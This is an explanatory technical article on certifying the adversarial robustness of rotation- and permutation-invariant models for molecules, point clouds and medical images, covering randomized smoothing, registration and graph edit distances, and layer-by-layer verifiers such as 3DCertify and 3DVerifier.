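# Certified robustness for models with built-in symmetry: molecules, point clouds and medical images

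## What does a robustness certificate prove, and what is an invariant model?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine learning model gives the same prediction for every input within a stated region around a given input. An invariant model gives the same prediction after a particular kind of transformation of its input, such as rotation. Invariance holds however large the transformation is, whereas a certificate usually covers any kind of change but only up to a certain size. Both properties matter for molecules, proteins, many medical images and LiDAR (three-dimensional laser) scans. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, and a small error in the position of one atom should not change a model's prediction of whether the molecule is toxic. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, describe their work as the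 first study of how a model's invariances can help to prove its robustness.

### Attacks, measurement errors and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to alter a model's output. In image classification, the change can be so small that a person can't see it, yet the network puts the original and changed images in different classes. Attackers usually find such changes with the same kind of gradient method that trains the network, applied to the input instead of the weights.

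In chemistry or medicine there may be no attacker, but Schuchardt and Günnemann point out that an attack can also represent the worst case of noisy or faulty data. If no perturbation of a given size changes the prediction, then no measurement error of that size does either. This includes an unlucky combination of small errors in many atoms, which random testing would almost never produce.

The obvious way to test a model is to attack it, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certified robustness and actual security, describe one such sequence, in which training on attacked examples stopped single-step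 attacks, multi-step attacks followed, and a new defence countered those before it too was broken.

A certificate rules out every attack in its region, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For a model f and an input x, it usually has the form

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. The certified region is then a ball around x, and r is the certified radius. The absence of a certificate means much less than its presence. Most certification methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify an input even though no harmful perturbation exists nearby.

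A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Its predictions would be certified on every input, but it would be useless. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified, for the wrong class. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is both correct and certified for a perturbation of a given size.

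### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analysing a model's internals. It builds a second classifier from any classifier g, the base classifier. To classify an input x, the method adds to each coordinate an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, runs g on the noisy copy, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier f returns the class that g is most likely to give for these noisy copies. The certificate applies to f, and g may remain as fragile as before.

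Let p be the probability that g gives the top class on a noisy copy of x. If p is greater than one half, the prediction of f stays the same within the radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the z for which that probability is p. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified radius is 0.233. With the same σ, the radius is 0.128 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. If the coordinates are atomic positions in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), a radius of 0.233 allows one atom to move by just under 0.233 Å, or all the atoms of a 20-atom molecule to move by about 0.052 Å each.

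The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose we know nothing about g except the value of p at x, and someone moves the input by Δ, so that the noise is centred at x + Δ. The probability of the top class may fall, by an amount that depends on where in the input space g gives that class. It falls furthest if g gives the top class at the points that are likely under the noise around x and unlikely under the noise around x + Δ. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of Δ. The worst-case classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to Δ, the top class on the near side and some other class beyond it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about the best possible statistical tests, guarantees that no other classifier with the same p does worse.

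For this linear classifier, the probability of the top class drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ). In the example with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the top class keeps a probability of at least 0.91 under a perturbation of length 0.1 and at least 0.63 under one of length 0.2. At length 0.233 the bound falls to one half and the guarantee ends. This is the best bound that can be derived from p alone, because for any perturbation longer than r, the linear classifier has exactly the observed p at x and its smoothed prediction changes. A certificate with this property is called tight. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the result, also give a version that uses the probability of the runner-up class and can yield a larger radius when there are more than two classes.

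For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling (the Monte Carlo method). They first draw a small batch of noisy copies to guess the top class, then a large fresh batch to count how often that class appears. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p and put that bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the user sets the error probability α. With α = 0.001, there is at most one chance in a thousand that the random draw of noisy copies produces a radius that is too large.

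This estimate limits the radius even for a perfect model. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). Schuchardt and Günnemann use 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, which gives a bound of about 0.9993. With σ = 0.1, the radius then cannot exceed about 0.32, and ten times as many samples would only raise this limit to about 0.38. If only 9,900 of the 10,000 noisy copies fall in the top class, the lower bound is about 0.987 rather than the observed 0.99, which reduces the radius from 0.233 to 0.22.

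A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p and the model's ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images correctly at radius 0.5, using σ = 0.25 and a smoothed classifier with an accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, the best setting was σ = 1.0, which certified 12% of test images correctly and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 44%.

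The formula is valid only if p is a share of all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses systems that discard some copies before the vote. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest agree, the top class accounts for only 9% of all the copies. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the certificate, giving a radius of exactly 0.1 in that example. The problem disappears if the set of retained inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Molecular structures without overlapping atoms do not form a convex set, so someone who removes implausible molecules before the vote cannot rely on this exception.

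### Groups, orbits and invariance

Spatial data often come as a list of N points in D dimensions, which can be written as an N × D matrix X with one row per point and one column per coordinate. A molecule of 20 atoms has a 20 × 3 matrix of positions, plus the chemical element of each atom. Randomized smoothing works on such matrices without modification, where ‖Δ‖ is now the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ.

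Three points in the plane are enough to show the relevant transformations. In the table, **1** is a column of ones, R is a rotation matrix, S is a reflection matrix, and P is a permutation matrix, which rearranges rows.

| Transformation | Formula | Rows of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | X | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) |
| Shift by t = (3, 1) | X + **1**tᵀ | (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 3) |
| Rotation by 90° | XRᵀ | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) |
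| Reflection, left to right | XSᵀ | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) |
| Swap of the first two rows | PX | (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) |

A set of transformations is a group if it includes the transformation that changes nothing, if applying any two members in succession has the same effect as applying a single member, and if each member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. All rotations of the plane form a group, but rotations by at most 10° do not, because two of them in a row can add up to 15°. The orbit of X is the set of all matrices that the group's transformations can turn X into. The orbit of the three points has six members under reordering, one for each order of the rows, and infinitely many under rotation.

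τX denotes the result of applying a transformation τ to X. A function f is invariant under a group if f(τX) = f(X) for every X and every τ in the group, so it has a single value on each orbit. One example is the largest distance between any two of the three points, which is √5 in every line of the table. A function is equivariant if f(τX) = τf(X), which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. The centre of the three points is at (1/3, 2/3). Shifting the points by (3, 1) also shifts their centre by (3, 1), to (10/3, 5/3), and rotating them by 90° rotates their centre by 90°, to (−2/3, 1/3). The centre is thus equivariant under shifts and rotations, and it is invariant under reordering.

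Whether a task calls for invariance or equivariance depends on its output. The class of a molecule or a scanned object should be invariant, but the forces on a molecule's atoms should turn as the molecule turns. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) use the forces example in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* to argue that some predictions have to change if a model is to count as robust. They combine reordering, rotation and shift in one formula, P(XRᵀ + **1**tᵀ), and compare two inputs by their action-induced distance, which is the distance left after aligning them as closely as the group allows. A task can also require both properties. In segmentation, where a model labels each point, the labels should stay the same under rotation but move with the rows under reordering.

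### Invariance by design and invariance from training

A network can be made invariant in several ways. Deep Sets and PointNet, two well-known designs for point data, apply the same small network to every point and then take a sum or a maximum, neither of which depends on the order of the rows. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) describes a more general method, which stacks equivariant layers and places one invariant operation at the end. It notes that a stack of invariant layers alone could represent fewer functions. Another method, from *Training or Architecture?* (2021), replaces each input with one fixed representative of its orbit before an ordinary network processes it. Sorting the rows does this for reordering, and moving the centre of the points to the origin does it for shifts.

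The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on many randomly rotated copies of each example so that it learns to ignore rotation. This often works well on average, but it does not guarantee that the outputs agree at every angle. A rare disagreement is harmless in many applications. However, if a proof assumes that f(τX) = f(X) for every τ, a single exception can make its conclusion false, so certificates that rely on exact invariance need a model that is invariant by construction.

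### White-box, black-box and gray-box certificates

Certification methods differ in what information about the model they use. A white-box certificate is computed from the model's weights and layers. Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with the range of values that each input coordinate can take under the allowed perturbations and computes, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. If the predicted class has the highest score for all values in the final ranges, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, and this guarantee has no sampling error. However, every type of layer needs its own analysis. Cullen and colleagues add that such methods require changes to training, restrict the choice of architecture and need time and memory that grow with the size of the model.

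A black-box certificate uses only how often the model gives each answer under random noise. Randomized smoothing is the standard method of this kind, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks and works with any architecture. It takes a lot of computation, typically requiring tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on 2019 hardware.

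A gray-box certificate adds a known fact about the model to the black-box statistics. Earlier researchers used facts about a classifier's gradients, or about which parts of a graph can influence a given prediction. Schuchardt and Günnemann use invariance. Their simplest method, the orbit-based certificate, takes a certified region and adds every transformed copy of the inputs in it. Invariance might also help because the black-box radius from randomized smoothing has to hold for every classifier with the observed p, including the linear one with its flat boundary. A rotation-invariant model cannot have that boundary, since rotating a set of points would carry some inputs from one side to the other. Excluding such classifiers from the proof cannot make the worst case worse, and may make it better.

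## Why do distances between raw coordinates mislead for molecules and point clouds?

The certified radius of randomized smoothing is a Euclidean distance between two matrices of coordinates. This distance compares each row of one matrix with the same-numbered row of the other, although the order of the rows and the direction of the axes are often arbitrary. Two matrices that describe the same molecule can therefore be farther apart than two that describe different molecules.

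### The symmetries of each domain

The atoms of a molecule and the points of a laser scan have no natural order. Software has to store them in some order, but any other order describes the same object. The energy of an isolated molecule also does not depend on its position or orientation. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (2024) defines two point clouds as isomorphic if reordering, rotation, shift and reflection can turn one into the other. The paper treats unlabelled points as the hardest case. Atoms are labelled by chemical element, so a carbon atom cannot be matched to an oxygen atom, and fewer reorderings need checking.

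Chemists also describe a molecule as a graph, in which atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if a bond joins atoms i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Renumbering the atoms reorders the rows and columns of A in the same way, giving PAPᵀ, where P is the permutation matrix for the renumbering, but the molecule stays the same.

A tissue slide has no "up", because the slice can lie on the glass at any angle. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, designed a tumour-detection network around the rotation and reflection symmetry of such images. An ordinary convolutional network responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, but its response can change if the pattern is rotated. *Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology* (2025) notes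 that even a slight rotation can sharply reduce performance on biomedical images.

The right symmetry depends on the task as well as the type of data. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a rotation-invariant distance may suit segmenting cell nuclei but not recognizing handwritten digits, because it would fail to distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Copies outside the ball and other objects inside it

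A ball around an object's raw coordinates leaves out rotated copies of the same object. Rotating a two-dimensional cloud X by an angle θ moves a point at distance ρ from the origin by 2ρ sin(θ/2), and the whole cloud by 2 sin(θ/2)‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm. Schuchardt and Günnemann tested their certificates on point clouds made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These clouds have an average norm of 10.67, so rotating a cloud of that size by 2° moves it by 2 · sin(1°) · 10.67 ≈ 0.37.

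This movement exceeds 0.32, the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples. A rotation of about 1.7° reaches the edge of the certified ball, and ten times as many samples would raise that limit only to just over 2°. Schuchardt and Günnemann ran one test that added a small random perturbation before the rotation. The share of inputs that ordinary randomized smoothing could certify fell almost to zero at 2°, even though the models were rotation-invariant by construction and the rotation itself could not have changed their predictions.

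The distance is large because every point contributes to it. Clouds from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D computer models of objects in 40 categories, have an average norm of 19.17. *TPC* (2022), a paper on certifying point-cloud models against transformations, gives an upper bound of θ‖X‖ on the distance a cloud X moves when rotated by θ radians. For a cloud of average norm rotated by 2°, the bound is 0.67. But each cloud has 1,024 points, so if the object is scaled to fit into a sphere of radius 1, a typical point moves by at most about 0.02.

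A larger ball would not solve the problem, because it would also contain different objects. A ball centered on a cloud with norm 10.67 must have a radius of 21.34 to include a half turn of that cloud. Every cloud with the same number of points and a norm of 10.67 or less also lies within that radius, so a classifier whose prediction is constant on the ball could not tell any of these clouds apart. No finite radius covers all shifts, since an object can move arbitrarily far away.

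Rotating a shape can change its raw coordinates more than destroying it does. Rotating the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) from the previous section by 90° about the origin moves it a Euclidean distance of 3.16, counting all the coordinates together. Collapsing its three points into their common centre destroys the triangle but moves it only 1.83. Any ball centred on the original triangle that contains the rotated one therefore also contains the collapsed one.

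Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that a prediction hardly counts as robust if someone can alter it without changing what the input represents. A model that isn't invariant to rotation may pass every test within a given distance of the original coordinates and still fail on a rotated copy just beyond that distance.

### Three requirements and the one distance that meets them

Schuchardt and colleagues start from an ordinary distance d, such as the Euclidean one, which measures small errors well but is affected by the symmetry. They look for a new distance d̂ that meets three requirements for a given group of transformations:

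1. Transforming the perturbed input does not change the distance: d̂(x, τx′) = d̂(x, x′) for every transformation τ in the group.
2. Inputs that were close before remain close: d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′).
3. Among all functions that meet the first two requirements, d̂ is the largest.

Without the third requirement, d̂ could be zero for every pair of inputs, which would satisfy the other two but make all objects indistinguishable. Requiring the largest possible function preserves as much of the original distance as the symmetry allows.

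Only one function meets all three requirements:

d̂(x, x′) = min over τ in the group of d(x, τx′).

This is the action-induced distance, and no other function qualifies. The first requirement makes d̂(x, x′) equal to d̂(x, τx′) for every τ, and the second makes d̂(x, τx′) at most d(x, τx′). So d̂(x, x′) cannot exceed the smallest of the values d(x, τx′). This minimum itself meets both requirements. Replacing x′ with a transformed copy doesn't change it, because the group contains the same possible alignments for both, and it is at most d(x, x′), because the group contains the transformation that changes nothing. The minimum is therefore the largest function that meets both requirements.

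The argument works only if the minimum is taken over a full group. If it covered only rotations by at most 10°, a copy turned by 15° would not be at distance zero, which violates the first requirement.

For the three points, the best alignment by reordering, rotation and shift gives these distances:

| Second set of points | Raw distance | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First two rows swapped | 1.41 | 0 |
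| Rotated by 90° | 3.16 | 0 |
| Shifted by (3, 1) | 5.48 | 0 |
| Second point moved onto the first | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All points moved to their centre | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The raw distance puts both damaged triangles closer to the original than the rotated copy, and alignment reverses this order.

An input is within an action-induced distance ε of x if it can be reached by changing x by at most ε in the original distance and then applying any transformation in the group. These inputs therefore combine a small measurement error with an arbitrary rotation. An orbit-based certificate covers a region of the same form, but Schuchardt and Günnemann had not discussed whether a task calls for a constant prediction throughout that region. The prediction should be constant there because of the three requirements, provided that the task has the symmetry. When the output should rotate with the input, as forces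 do, the comparison of outputs must also account for the rotation.

The formula transforms only x′. This is enough for shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings, because applying the same one to both inputs leaves the Euclidean distance between them unchanged. Scaling both inputs changes the distance, so if the definition allowed both to shrink, any two clouds could come arbitrarily close together. Schuchardt and colleagues show that whenever transforming both inputs gives a smaller distance than transforming one, the smaller distance violates the third requirement.

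### Registration distance and graph edit distance

For point clouds under reordering, rotation and shift, the action-induced distance is

min over P, R and t of ‖X − P(X′Rᵀ + **1**tᵀ)‖,

which researchers in computer vision already knew as the registration distance. Schuchardt and colleagues do not claim to have invented it, only to have justified its use in defining robustness. Their version excludes reflections, so a molecule and its mirror image can remain apart. If reordering is the only symmetry, the formula reduces to the correspondence distance, which matches the rows of the two matrices as well as possible without moving either cloud.

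Moving the centres of both clouds to the origin gives the shift that minimises the distance. If the matching between the points is known, the singular value decomposition of XᵀX′ then gives the best rotation. Finding the rotation and the matching together is difficult because the best choice of each depends on the other.

Chemists compare structures with the root-mean-square deviation, which is the aligned distance divided by the square root of the number of atoms. *Similarity of particle systems using an invariant root mean square deviation measure* (2021) presents an algorithm for computing it and compares its run time with those of two existing algorithms on arrangements of silicon atoms. The new algorithm never took more than 0.07 seconds per pair, whereas one of the existing algorithms took up to 371.8 seconds. All three were slowest on highly symmetric arrangements, such as nearly perfect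 crystals.

Even deciding whether the aligned distance is zero can be hard. *Exact Recovery with Symmetries for Procrustes Matching* (2016) shows that this is equivalent to deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renumbering their nodes, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The proof turns each graph into a set of points that may need about as many dimensions as the graph has nodes, so it doesn't imply that the problem is equally hard for three-dimensional molecules.

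For graphs, the original distance is the number of edges that someone has to insert or delete to turn one adjacency matrix into the other. The graph edit distance is the minimum of this count over all renumberings. For example, if water's oxygen atom is listed first, the bonds join atoms 1–2 and 1–3, but if it is listed second, they join atoms 1–2 and 2–3. Going from one description to the other takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, although the molecule is the same. Breaking one of its bonds takes only one edit. The graph edit distance is zero for the renumbered molecule and one for the broken one.

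Schuchardt and colleagues also let insertions, deletions and changes to node attributes count differently toward the distance. If inserting an edge counts as four and deleting one counts as one, a budget of four allows one insertion or four deletions. Deciding whether a graph edit distance is below a given value is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. However, a certificate does not need to compute the distance if the model is invariant under renumbering.

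### Chamfer, Hausdorff and transport distances

Researchers who attack point-cloud models often use other distances that don't depend on the order of the points. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) uses such distances because some of its attacks add points, so the original and altered matrices have different numbers of rows. Each point in the altered cloud is matched to the nearest original point. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between matched points, and the Chamfer distance is the average gap. When an attack only moves points slightly, the pairing is clear from the start, and *Eidos* (Zhang, 2024) uses the ordinary Euclidean distance.

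The Hausdorff distance, which takes a maximum, is much more sensitive to outliers than the Chamfer distance, which takes an average. If one of 1,024 points moves to a distance of 1 from the rest of the cloud, the Hausdorff distance becomes 1, while the Chamfer distance rises to only about 0.001. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) therefore uses both. It also notes that the Chamfer distance violates the triangle inequality, so the total distance after two small steps can exceed the sum of their lengths.

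The one-sided Hausdorff distance in that paper also does not account for original points that no longer have a counterpart, because it only measures how far each altered point is from the nearest original one. If all three points of the triangle move to (0, 0), each lies on an original point and the distance is zero. A certificate for a small one-sided Hausdorff distance would therefore have to cover the object's collapse to a single point. Also measuring how far each original point is from the nearest altered one prevents this.

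Optimal-transport distances instead look for the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. Like the correspondence distance, the earth mover's distance between clouds of equal size uses the best one-to-one matching, but it adds up the distances the points move rather than taking the square root of their summed squares. *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) gives its running time as proportional to n³ log n for n points and describes this as impractical for large clouds. Some certificates for graphs allow a node to be matched partly to several others, which makes the calculation easier but gives a more pessimistic estimate of the model's robustness.

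If a distance is already invariant under a group, minimising it over that group doesn't change it. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore conclude that earlier results with such distances remain valid under their definition. But the Chamfer, Hausdorff and earth mover's distances are invariant only under reordering. For example, the Hausdorff distance from the triangle's copy, rotated by 90°, to the original is 2. To make this distance independent of pose, we must also minimise it over all rotations and shifts, and *A new compressed cover tree for k-nearest neighbour search* (2022) notes that the exact calculation takes a lot of computation even in two dimensions.

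Rotating or shifting a point cloud leaves the distances between its points unchanged, so comparing two clouds by these distances avoids the search for a rotation. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (Sverdlov, Rosen and Dym, 2025) compares this measure, called the hard Gromov-Wasserstein distance, to the registration distance that also allows reflections. Both are zero for exactly the same pairs of clouds, but no constant factor converts one into the other, even for clouds of bounded size.

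For a flat molecule, a budget expressed in pairwise distances permits much larger movements out of the plane than within it. Suppose six atoms form a regular hexagon with sides of 1 Å, and one atom moves out of the plane by 0.01 Å. The registration distance is about 0.007 Å, but the distance from the atom to each neighbour grows by only 0.00005 Å. Moving the atom one tenth as far divides the registration distance by ten and the change in pairwise distances by a hundred. Sverdlov and colleagues prefer the registration distance for point sets because they consider it more natural. Its budget also corresponds directly to how far the atoms move.

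### A limited range of angles

Other methods certify a model against a specified range of transformations. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) presents 3DCertify, a white-box method that divides a range of rotation angles into 2° pieces and checks each one. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of rotation axes. The experiments certify PointNet for rotations of up to ±5° around two axes and ±3° around three. The smoothing method in *TPC* certifies rotations around any axis up to a chosen angle by checking a finite set of rotations and bounding the error between them.

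These methods are useful for models whose answers may change when the input is rotated. They suit tasks in which only small rotations are harmless, such as recognising objects in photographs with a clear top and bottom. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that limiting the range of transformations implicitly assumes that larger ones produce inputs that are easy to recognise as unusual. This assumption fails for molecules, because a molecule rotated by 180° is the same molecule and no more unusual than before.

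A certificate for every rotation would remove the limit on the angle but still cover only exact rotated copies of the input. This is the special case ε = 0 in the framework of Schuchardt and colleagues, where an attacker can apply any transformation in the group but make no other change. If one atom moves by 0.01 Å relative to the others, no rotation of the original molecule can reproduce the new structure, so the certificate does not apply. With a large enough ε, the definition covers this displacement at every orientation of the molecule.

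## Why are invariant models hard to certify?

To guarantee a prediction for every orientation of a molecule or a scanned object, we need a model that is exactly invariant to rotation and a proof that small displacements don't change its prediction. White-box methods are hard to apply to such models because the layers that create rotation invariance are difficult to bound. Randomized smoothing doesn't require analysing layers, but it certifies a new classifier, which may not be invariant even if the original is.

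### Layer-by-layer bounds for PointNet

White-box methods such as interval bound propagation enclose every allowed input in a box or another simple shape, then pass that shape through the network layer by layer. Nonlinear layers usually make the shape larger than the true set of outputs, so a verifier can fail to certify a robust prediction.

3DCertify, from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, was the first such verifier for point clouds. It works on PointNet, whose max-pooling layer takes the maximum of each feature over all points. This layer makes PointNet invariant to the order of the points, but it also makes the verifier much less precise. Suppose the layer returns the larger of two numbers, a between −1 and 0.25 and b between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, the verifier on which 3DCertify builds, bounds the result below by b and above by 1. 3DCertify uses the upper bound 0.25 + 0.75b,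 which is much lower when b is near zero. The time to find such bounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify divides the inputs into groups of up to ten and then takes the maximum of the groups' maxima.

Large point clouds are still hard to certify, even with the better bound. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects that each method certified for rotations of up to ±3° around the vertical axis, without splitting the range into smaller intervals.

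| Points per cloud | DeepPoly | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| 64 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| 256 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| 1,024 | 28.1 | 37.1 |

By dividing a ±60° range into 2° pieces, 3DCertify can certify 95.7% of correctly classified 64-point objects. Rotation around all three axes is harder to certify. Without dividing the range, the certified share falls from 73.9% at ±1° to 8.7% at ±1.5°. Some of these failures come from PointNet rather than the verifier, because PointNet is not rotation-invariant and no method can certify a prediction that changes under rotation. The paper cites an attack on point-cloud models that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of only ±2.81°.

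When the points can move independently, the training method strongly affects how many predictions can be certified. In one experiment, every coordinate of a 64-point cloud could change by up to 0.01. An ordinarily trained PointNet with max-pooling was 85.7% accurate, but 3DCertify could not certify any of its predictions. Training on adversarial examples raised the certified share of correct predictions to 22.2%. Training the network to keep its interval bounds narrow raised that share to 91.4%, but lowered accuracy to 77.6%.

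Average-pooling is also invariant to reordering, and because it is linear, DeepPoly can represent it exactly. Combined with training on attacked examples, it raised the certified share from 22.2% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 80.1%. Invariance to reordering therefore doesn't have to make a network hard to bound.

These results do not translate directly into the Euclidean radii of randomized smoothing. The box in this experiment allows all 64 points to move at once, by a combined Euclidean distance of up to 0.14. But a change of more than 0.01 in any one coordinate falls outside the box, so the largest Euclidean ball inside it has a radius of 0.01.

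### Learned alignment

The full PointNet also contains a small network called a T-Net, which computes a matrix from the cloud and multiplies the cloud by it to bring the object into a standard pose. 3DCertify cannot bound this step efficiently, because both factors of the product depend on the perturbed input. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, solve this problem with linear bounds on products. If a lies between l_a and u_a, and b lies between l_b and u_b, then

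l_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·l_b ≤ ab ≤ u_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·u_b.

The lower bound follows from (a − l_a)(b − l_b) ≥ 0, and the upper bound from (a − l_a)(u_b − b) ≥ 0. At the midpoints of both ranges, the gap between the bounds is half the product of the ranges' widths. The gap is 0.02 if a and b both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and 2 if they both lie between 0 and 2. The gap grows a hundredfold when both ranges become ten times wider, which quickly becomes a problem in a network that repeatedly multiplies perturbed quantities.

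On a nine-layer PointNet without a T-Net, with 64 points and average-pooling, 3DVerifier certified an average change of 0.0044 per coordinate, compared with 0.0034 for 3DCertify. Each step of the search for the largest certifiable change took 8.9 seconds with 3DVerifier and 92 with 3DCertify. The better of two attacks fooled the network with an average change of 0.0166, nearly four times the change 3DVerifier certified. When Mu and colleagues limited the Euclidean distance that each point could move, they certified an average of 0.0146, and the better attack fooled the network at 0.387. The network's actual robustness lies somewhere in the wide gap between the certified distance and the attack's.

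With a T-Net, the certified distances are much larger and hard to interpret. For a nine-layer network with average-pooling on 512 points, the reported average is 1.196 per point. ModelNet40 clouds usually fit into a sphere of radius 1, so a budget above 1 would allow every point to move to the centre. If two objects of different classes both had such budgets, the network would have to assign the same collapsed cloud to both classes, which is impossible. Either the clouds had a larger scale, the figure does not measure how far each point can move, or the bounds are invalid. A difference in scale or measurement is plausible because the distances found by attacks are also several times larger than for the networks without a T-Net.

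A T-Net learns to align objects from examples, so it doesn't guarantee exact rotation invariance. PointNet's invariance to reordering is exact, but neither verifier uses it to enlarge the certified region. Schuchardt and Günnemann observe that earlier white-box methods treat invariant operations as components that happen to be in a network. The guarantee therefore covers a region around one list of coordinates, with the points in one order and, apart from any specified range of rotations, one orientation.

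### Why exact alignment jumps

Aligning every point cloud before classifying it can make a model exactly rotation-invariant. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a centred cloud X spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix XᵀX, and each eigenvalue measures the spread along its direction. Rotating the cloud to line these directions up with the coordinate axes gives all rotated copies the same pose, except that each direction can point either way.

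The pose can jump when two eigenvalues are equal. Take an equilateral triangle with corners at distance 1 from its centre and one corner pointing straight up. Its spread is the same in every direction, so its two eigenvalues are equal. Stretching it horizontally by 1% makes the horizontal direction the longest, and the aligned triangle still has a corner pointing up. Stretching it vertically by 1% instead makes the vertical direction the longest, so PCA turns the triangle by 90°. The two stretched triangles are 0.017 apart before alignment but about 0.90 apart afterwards, even if we match their corners in the best order. Smaller stretches bring the inputs closer without removing the jump.

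The axes turn quickly when two eigenvalues are close, even before they cross. In two dimensions, suppose XᵀX has diagonal entries that differ by 1 and zeros elsewhere. Changing the off-diagonal entries to 0.01 turns the axes by 0.6°. If the diagonal entries differ by only 0.01, the same change turns the axes by 32°. Nearly equal eigenvalues are common in practice, since bowls, vases and benzene molecules spread about equally in at least two directions.

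Schuchardt and Günnemann's rotation-invariant PointNet averages the class scores over eight PCA poses, one for each combination of signs. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, it averages over all six orders of the axes as well, for a total of 48 poses. The averaging removes the arbitrary choice of sign, but the scores can still jump when the number of poses changes from 8 to 48.

A better rule for choosing the pose cannot always solve this problem. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that for several common groups, no continuous rule can select one representative from each orbit. For reordering, for example, sorting points in the plane by their first coordinate is discontinuous, even though sorting a list of numbers is continuous. If the points are (0, 0) and (0.01, 5), moving the second point to (−0.01, 5) reverses their order and changes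 the sorted matrix by about 7. The paper also proves that, for rotations in the plane, averaging over a finite number of equally weighted poses cannot guarantee continuity. It instead gives the poses weights that depend on the input, so that a pose's weight can fall gradually to zero.

A jump in the pose may not change the prediction, because the network may assign both poses to the same class. But a white-box verifier has to include every pose that the allowed inputs can produce. If the eigenvalues can cross, it has to pass a set containing very different poses through the remaining layers, which is likely to make the bounds on the class scores too wide to certify the prediction.

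### Distances, angles and neighbour graphs

Other rotation-invariant networks avoid alignment by computing quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. Angles are sensitive to small movements when points are close together. If two points are 0.02 apart and one of them moves by 0.01, the direction between them can turn by up to 30°, compared with 0.6° if they are 1 apart. Computing an angle also involves dividing by two lengths and applying an inverse cosine, and a verifier has to bound each step.

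Some equivariant networks describe directions with spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the coordinates of a unit vector. They multiply these by features from earlier layers, which also depend on the perturbed positions. Bounding a T-Net involves the same difficulty in a single multiplication, whereas these networks can have many in each layer.

Neighbour graphs add another difficulty because their connections can change abruptly as points move. DGCNN, one of the networks that Schuchardt and Günnemann made rotation-invariant, connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. If the 20th and 21st neighbours are almost equally far away, a tiny movement can swap them. With one such uncertain neighbour for each of 1,024 points, there could be up to 2¹⁰²⁴ different graphs, far too many to check one by one. Networks for molecules often let a neighbour's influence fade to zero at a fixed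 distance. This removes the abrupt change, but the nonlinear functions of distance and angle remain.

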